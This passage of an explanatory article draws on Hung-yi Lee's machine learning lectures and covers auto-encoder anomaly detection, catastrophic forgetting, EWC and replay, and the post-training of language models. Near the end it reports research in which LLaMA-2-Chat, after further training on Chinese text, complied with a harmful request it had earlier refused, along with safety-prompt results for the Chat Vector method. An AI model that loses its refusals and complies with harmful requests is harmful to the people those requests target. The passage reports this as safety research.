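| Boss | 0.866 | Add a classifier, with random noise as anomalies, or use one-class methods based on generative adversarial networks | 4,364,140 | 1.5 to 3 hours |

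The simple model has 67 times as many parameters as the medium one but a much lower score. This fits the idea that a larger auto-encoder can copy more things, including anomalies, and the guide advises students to try smaller models. But the two models also differ in design. The medium model is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image and so suits pictures. The simple model is fully connected, with a separate parameter for every link between a pixel value and a unit in the next layer. In the course's sample code, over 99% of the simple model's parameters are in its first and last layers, and its middle layer has only three numbers, so it may do badly because it copies normal faces poorly rather than because it copies anomalies well. The boss model is also the largest of the four. A fair test of size would vary the width of one design and keep the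 rest fixed.

The step from medium to strong adds only 240 parameters, so size can't explain that gain. But the step introduces both batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside the network during training) and far more training. One student beat the thresholds, scoring 0.901 on the public leaderboard and 0.893 on the private one, and ranked 104th of 1,193.

Using noise as artificial anomalies turns the task back into two-class classification and brings back the difficulty Lee began with. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that artificial anomalies must match the distribution of the real ones, which nobody knows. Random noise looks nothing like a face from another dataset, so a classifier could learn to reject noise without learning much about unusual faces.

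### Do anomalies really reconstruct badly?

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an auto-encoder can perfectly rebuild an input that is arbitrarily far from its training data. They start with linear auto-encoders, which only multiply and add. Suppose every normal input is a pair of equal numbers, such as (2, 2). The encoder can store the average of the pair, and the decoder can output it twice. This auto-encoder rebuilds (3, 5) as (4, 4), which gives an error, but it rebuilds (1000, 1000) exactly, even if the training data never went above 10. In general, the best linear auto-encoder rebuilds every point on a flat surface through the data with zero error, however far the point is from the training data.

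Many modern nonlinear networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far enough from the data, moving further out no longer switches any units on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. In tests on two-dimensional data, Bouman and Heskes found regions of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the training points. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, did better there. But when the data formed two clusters, these networks still had low errors in part of the gap between the clusters, much as a single Gaussian would wrongly assign that gap high probability.

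Bouman and Heskes then showed that an auto-encoder can rebuild anomalies well even when its middle layer is very narrow. They trained a convolutional auto-encoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with only two numbers in the middle layer. They searched the possible pairs of numbers, decoded each into an image and measured the network's error in rebuilding it. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. With 0s and 1s, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a lowest training error of 1.61.

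These experiments show that such failures exist but don't measure how common they are. The images came from the network's own decoder, which makes them unusually easy for it to rebuild, and real anomalies may never look like them. Bouman and Heskes also report that the problem depended on the digits chosen and the random starting parameters, and that bad regions could vanish after one pass over the data and return after the next. Some generalisation is also welcome, as in one region of low error that contained slanted 1s, which were rare in the training data but still 1s. They warn that a developer without anomalies to test on can't tell whether a detector that seems to work will miss the next one, so they recommend searching for anomalies that the detector rebuilds well before relying on it.

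Particle physicists ran into the problem with inputs they had not specially searched for. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained a small auto-encoder on simulated jets, or sprays of particles, from top quarks. The anomalies were simulated jets containing invisible dark matter. ROC AUC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the reconstruction error reached its minimum. Narrowing the middle layer from six numbers to as few as two made no difference. Under NTU's instructions, students stop training when the error stops falling, which here would have produced a detector about as good as chance. Longer training seemed to help with the faces, so neither result gives a general rule for when to stop.

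### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

The CMS Collaboration's remedy is to penalise good reconstruction in the wrong places. It treats the reconstruction error $E_\theta(x)$ as defining a probability distribution:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{\Omega_\theta}$$

The constant $\Omega_\theta$ makes the total probability 1. During training, the computer draws samples from this distribution by repeatedly moving some starting points towards lower error, with a little added noise. If the network accurately rebuilds inputs unlike the training data, some samples should end up at those inputs. Training then reduces the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the real data, roughly the work needed to move one set of points onto the other. The resulting detector separated the dark matter jets well, although it had seen none in training.

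This requires a lot of computation, and the distance calculation alone takes about 90% of the computing time for each batch. The jets also had only eight features each, while a Homework 8 image has 12,288 numbers, and the distance gets harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. The CMS Collaboration suggests a faster approximation for such data but does not test it.

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues respond directly to Bouman and Heskes. They rebuilt the detector for 4s, 5s and 7s and tested it with the other seven digits as anomalies. Its ROC AUC was 0.866, so a detector with serious blind spots can still do fairly well on average. Widening the middle layer from two numbers to nine raised the AUC to 0.893. Yamaç and colleagues explain that an auto-encoder can copy anomalies if it has too much freedom and lose details of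 the normal data if it has too little. This is another reason not to read the Homework 8 results as a case for the smallest possible model.

Their main addition is a loss called Push and Pull. The computer damages a normal input $s$ to get $\tilde{s}$, and the auto-encoder turns $\tilde{s}$ into $\hat{s}$. With $d$ for distance, the loss is

$$d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\{0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\}$$

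The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, as in the denoising auto-encoders that Lee also teaches. The second pushes it away from the damaged input, by a margin that grows with the damage and with a chosen number $\alpha$. On the digits, this alone raised ROC AUC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Adding masking, a sparsity penalty and a second auto-encoder that works on the first one's short vectors brought it to 0.929. The second auto-encoder helped most with 1s, which the first had rebuilt well.

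The gains were much larger on damaged photographs. Across 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater scenes, a plain auto-encoder had an average ROC AUC of 0.504, no better than guessing, because it rebuilt nearly every image well. Push and Pull raised the average to 0.929. A variational auto-encoder, which adds randomness to the short vector, scored 0.133 on blur. Blurred photographs have less detail to rebuild, so it rebuilt them better than sharp ones and ranked them as more normal.

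Push and Pull was trained with artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater scenes, yet it scored 0.946 on rain and 0.967 on underwater scenes. Artificial anomalies can therefore help with some kinds of damage that they don't imitate. But the theoretical guarantee covers only damage similar to that used in training, and the results were weaker when the anomalies were different objects. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the full method averaged 0.717, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method tested. In that comparison, Yamaç and colleagues also used a validation set containing anomalies to choose which version of each model to keep, and a developer may not have such a set.

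Researchers still use plain reconstruction error, sometimes with added checks. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) describes training ten auto-encoders on starlight and flagging objects with large errors on several of them. Flags then depend less on one network's random initialisation, but the method still misses an unusual star that all ten networks reconstruct well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, cautions that a large error does not translate into a probability that something is wrong. A developer still needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision, and choosing one well requires at least a few real anomalies.

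## Lifelong learning: why networks forget and how to limit it

When a developer knows the data have changed, an obvious response is to label some of the new data and keep training. In his 2021 lecture *Life Long Learning*, Lee gives a counterexample to the common idea that an AI can learn one task after another this way and end up able to do them all.

Lee trains a small network, with three layers of 50 neurons each, to read noisy handwritten digits, then trains it further on clean ones. The table also shows results for the opposite order and for training on both sets together.

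| Training so far | Accuracy on noisy digits | Accuracy on clean digits |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy digits | 90% | 96% |
| Noisy, then clean | 80% | 97% |
| Clean digits | 62% | 97% |
| Clean, then noisy | 90% | 97% |
| Both together | 89% | 98% |

Further training on clean digits raised the network's accuracy on them by one percentage point but lowered its accuracy on the noisy digits by ten. This is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on an earlier task after training on a new one. The network is large enough for both tasks, since it reaches 89% on noisy digits and 98% on clean ones when it trains on them together.

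The loss of accuracy can be much larger. Lee also shows a model that learns the 20 question-answering tasks in the bAbI dataset one after another. According to a student's notes on the lecture, also titled *Life Long Learning*, accuracy on the fifth task fell to zero once the model had trained on the sixth. A model trained on all 20 tasks at once did well on many of them.

Early researchers expected networks to forget less than they do. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic forgetting even after brief training on new data.

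Networks forget because gradient descent uses only the current data. Some parameter settings work for both noisy and clean digits, but once training uses only clean digits, nothing in the loss keeps the parameters at one of those settings.

Joint training avoids the problem but needs more storage and computation with every task. To learn its thousandth task, a model would need stored data from the 999 earlier ones and would have to train on all of them again. Researchers therefore use joint training mainly as an upper bound for comparing other methods. Keeping a separate model for each task also takes more and more storage, and nothing learned on one task can help with another. According to van de Ven and colleagues, developers in industry tend to accept the extra computation and periodically retrain the whole network from scratch.

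Training on the tasks in a better order is sometimes enough to prevent forgetting. When the network learns the clean digits first, it forgets nothing. But a model in use has to learn from new data in the order they arrive.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Lee writes $R_{i,j}$ for the performance on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $R_{0,j}$ for that of an untrained network. For $T$ tasks, he defines three measures:

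$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - R_{0,i}\right)$$

Accuracy is the average score across tasks at the end of training. Backward transfer is the average change in an old task's score since the model finished training on it, and it is usually negative. Forward transfer is how much earlier training helps on a task the model has not yet trained on.

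When the network trains on noisy digits and then clean ones, its average accuracy is (80 + 97)/2 = 88.5%, and backward transfer is 80 − 90 = −10 points. An untrained network would get about 10% right by chance, so forward transfer is about 86 points. Training in the opposite order gives zero backward transfer and 93.5% accuracy, the same accuracy as joint training.

Backward transfer isn't enough on its own to judge a network, because one that gets no further training also scores zero. In Lee's example, stopping after the noisy digits would even have given a higher accuracy (93%) than going on to train on the clean ones.

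### Protecting the parameters that matter

Most of the lecture's technical detail concerns one idea: let training change the parameters that old tasks don't depend on, and hold the others in place. Lee adds a penalty to the new task's loss $L$:

$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i b_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^b)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^b$ is the value of parameter $i$ after the previous tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance weight $b_i$, which Lee calls a "guard", measures how much the old tasks depend on that parameter. If every $b_i$ is zero, nothing prevents catastrophic forgetting. If every $b_i$ is very large, the parameters can't move and the network can't learn the new task, which Lee calls intransigence.

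A case with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose training on the old task ended at (0, 0), and the old loss is $9\theta_2^2$, which depends only on the second parameter. The new loss is $(\theta_1-3)^2 + (\theta_2-3)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, setting the slopes of $L'$ to zero gives $\theta_i = 3/(1+b_i)$.

| Importance weights | Parameters after training | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
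| (0, 0) | (3, 3) | 81 | 0 |
| (9, 9) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.81 | 14.58 |
| (0, 9) | (3, 0.3) | 0.81 | 7.29 |

With no protection, the model learns the new task perfectly but ruins its performance on the old one. Protecting both parameters equally preserves performance on the old task but leaves the loss on the new task close to its starting value of 18. Protecting only the second parameter preserves the old task just as well, and the loss on the new task is half what it is with equal protection.

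The remaining problem is to find the right weights for a network with millions of parameters. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They start from Bayes' rule. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

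The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss, and the last does not depend on $\theta$. The middle term, $\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$, contains all the information about the parameters that comes from the old data. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ by a bell curve centred on the old parameters. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty its squared form, with $b_i = F_i/2$.

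$F_i$ is an entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, the computer runs the old task's examples through the trained network, takes the slope of the log probability of a label with respect to parameter $i$, squares it and averages:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A large value means that a small change in the parameter strongly affects the network's predictions. Near a minimum, $F_i$ also approximates the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. In the example above, the second derivatives of the old loss are 0 and 18, so EWC would choose the penalty weights (0, 9). The penalty then equals the old loss, which gives the same result as joint training.

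EWC's simple approximation of the old loss holds only near the old parameters and treats each parameter separately. If the old loss were $(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$, changing both parameters by the same amount would leave it unchanged, but EWC would still penalize the change.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks that each scramble the pixels of the same handwritten digits in a different fixed way. Plain training forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every parameter reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC did well on both. They also trained one agent on sets of ten Atari video games, counting a game as 1 if the agent reached human level. Without EWC the total stayed below 1 out of 10, and with it the agent learned several games. This agent also had a few parameters reserved for each game and a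 module that recognised which game it was playing, so its performance did not come from the penalty alone.

Lee lists four other ways to set $b_i$:

- Synaptic Intelligence (SI) adds up how much each parameter's movements lowered the loss during training.
- Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to each parameter, which requires no labels.
- RWalk combines the measures of EWC and SI.
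- Sliced Cramer Preservation (SCP) compares distributions of outputs, to avoid overestimating importance and so causing intransigence.

The lecture also covers methods that don't weight parameters. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores some old examples and uses them to compute the direction that would improve the old task. If the new task's update points against that direction, GEM replaces it with the closest update that doesn't. For example, if the old task's direction is (0, 1) and the new task's is (1, −1), GEM moves along (1, 0). Progressive neural networks freeze the old network and add a new one for each task, which can use the old one's features. Nothing is forgotten, but the model grows with every task. PackNet instead starts with one large network and reserves some of its parameters for each task. Generative replay trains a second network to produce imitation examples of old tasks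 and mixes them into the new data. The generator also takes up space, but according to the student's notes, Lee said that generative replay often performs nearly as well as joint training.

### Homework 14 and the three scenarios

NTU's *Hw14 Lifelong Learning* (2021) used five pixel permutations of MNIST as tasks. The sample code trained a fixed-size network on each task in turn, with ten passes per task, and took about 20 minutes for each method. The six methods were EWC, MAS, SI, RWalk, SCP and a baseline with no protection against forgetting.

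This assignment had no leaderboard. Students answered 25 multiple-choice questions worth 0.4 points each, 15 of them on the sample code. The course website showed a score before the deadline, but NTU warned that it was calculated using an incorrect answer key, so students couldn't find the right choices by trial and error.

For each method, students had to work out whether computing the importance weights requires labels. For EWC, this depends on the version. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) explain in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, one of the quiz readings, that $y_n$ in the formula for $F_i$ can be either the true label or the network's own prediction, and that the choice made little difference to their results.

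Their main point is that a method's success depends on what information the model has when someone uses it. The 2022 quiz, reproduced in *李宏毅-ML2022-HW14-Lifelong Learning*, illustrates this with a machine that learns to recognize cats and dogs at home, then giraffes and elephants at the zoo. In task-incremental learning, the machine is told that a picture comes from home and only has to choose between cat and dog. In class-incremental learning, it isn't told this and must choose among all four animals. In domain-incremental learning, which lies between the two, the machine isn't told which task it faces, but the possible answers are the same for every task. Permuted MNIST is an example, since the answer is always a digit from 0 to 9 however the pixels are scrambled.

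van de Ven and Tolias tested all three scenarios. Besides permuted MNIST, with ten permutations, they used split MNIST, in which the network learns 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. In the domain-incremental version of split MNIST, it only has to say whether a digit is the first or second of its pair.

| Method | Split, task-incremental | Split, domain-incremental | Split, class-incremental | Permuted, domain-incremental | Permuted, class-incremental |
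|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% | 78.5% | 17.3% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| SI | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% | 95.3% | 29.3% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% | 95.1% | 92.2% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The penalties work nearly as well as replay on the kind of task used in the homework, but they fail on split MNIST when the network isn't given the pair of digits each image belongs to. A network scores 20% if it labels every image as an 8 or a 9.

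The EWC penalty cannot prevent this. While the network trains only on 8s and 9s, it can lower its loss by raising the scores of 8 and 9 for every image. The parameters that produce those two scores were not used in the earlier tasks, so EWC assigns them no importance and lets them change freely. Replay puts old and new digits in the same batch, so the network has to distinguish between them.

A student who ran only the homework's code could therefore overrate weight penalties, though the quiz did cover the three scenarios. The replay result came from handwritten digits, which are easy to generate, and van de Ven and Tolias left open whether replay would do as well with more complicated data.

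### From replay to language models

Language models are a natural place to try replay because they already generate text. *LAMOL* (Sun, Ho and Lee, 2019) trains a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, both to answer questions and to generate complete training examples. Before each new task, the model generates imitation examples of the old tasks, then trains on them together with the new examples. With a replay ratio of 0.2, it generates 200 imitation examples for 1,000 new ones.

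LAMOL was tested on three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, identifying who did what in it, and tracking a customer's requests in a dialogue. Averaged over all six task orders, plain fine-tuning scored 39.3, MAS 41.6, GEM 42.8 and EWC 47.0. LAMOL scored 79.7, close to the 81.5 of joint training, and even with a ratio of 0.05 it scored 74.9.

Lee's group also worked on speech. In *Towards lifelong learning of end-to-end ASR*, Chang, Lee and Lee (2021) trained a speech recogniser on three very different datasets in turn. Their methods, which included new ways to choose which old data to save, cut the word error rate by 28.7% relative to plain fine-tuning.

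In his 2025 lecture, Lee discusses post-training, the further training of a finished general-purpose model. The developer often has the model's parameters but not its original training data. Lee wants post-training to achieve the intended change, carry it over to related questions and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. He calls this last goal locality. In one example, he fine-tunes a chat model to answer that Hung-yi Lee is the best-looking person in the world. The model could reach a low loss by answering "Hung-yi Lee" to any question that begins with "Who is", because the loss is computed only on the training question.

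Post-training can also remove safety behaviour. Lee describes a case in which Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat was trained further on Chinese text so that it would reply in Chinese. It did, but it also complied with a harmful request that the original model had refused.

One remedy he suggests is the 2021 penalty, with the finished model's parameters in place of $\theta^b$. Another is LAMOL-style replay. The model generates its own questions and answers, or answers questions written by people, and the developer mixes these into the new data.

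A third remedy needs no old data and no extra training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, a paper Lee co-wrote, start from LLaMA-2's base model, which has not yet learned to chat or refuse. They train it on Chinese text, then add the difference between Meta's chat model and the base model, parameter by parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Chinese}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

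They tested models with 13 billion parameters on 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven safety categories, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. All three models below were further trained on Chinese text and then on Chinese instructions.

| Starting model | Unsafe replies, insults | Unsafe replies, crime |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Chat model | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Base model, with the difference added at the end | 7.5% | 2.5% |

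Adding the difference afterwards gave safer replies than training the chat model further. But the comparison omits the original chat model, so it doesn't measure how much safety the Chinese training removed. The method also has side effects. When Huang and colleagues applied it to another Chinese model that had no instruction training, only 20.9% of its replies to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Adding half the difference instead raised this to 99.9%, but unsafe replies about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. With instruction training first, half the difference worked well for both language and safety.

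Lee's first advice is to avoid post-training if possible. He compares it to brain surgery and suggests trying a better prompt or letting the model look up information before changing any parameters.

Later evidence points to a milder loss of knowledge. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They counted the questions that a model got right before post-training but wrong after it, and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses in knowledge of culture. Some apparent losses occurred because models no longer followed the required answer format.

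Harmon and colleagues also found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting. However, they averaged a model's parameters from before and after training, while Chat Vector adds the difference between a chat model's parameters and its base model's to a separately trained model. Their result is a reason to test each merge, but it doesn't refute Chat Vector.

Some evidence supports training a model on text it generated itself. *Retaining by Doing*, a 2025 paper, links this to lower forgetting and finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which uses prepared answers. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from both methods, so the advantage may depend on the setting.

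Knowledge tests can miss the kind of loss Lee found in LLaMA-2-Chat. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 80 billion parameters and found that post-training also caused marked changes in robustness and default behaviour. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model therefore needs to test its refusals separately, even if its knowledge scores do not fall.
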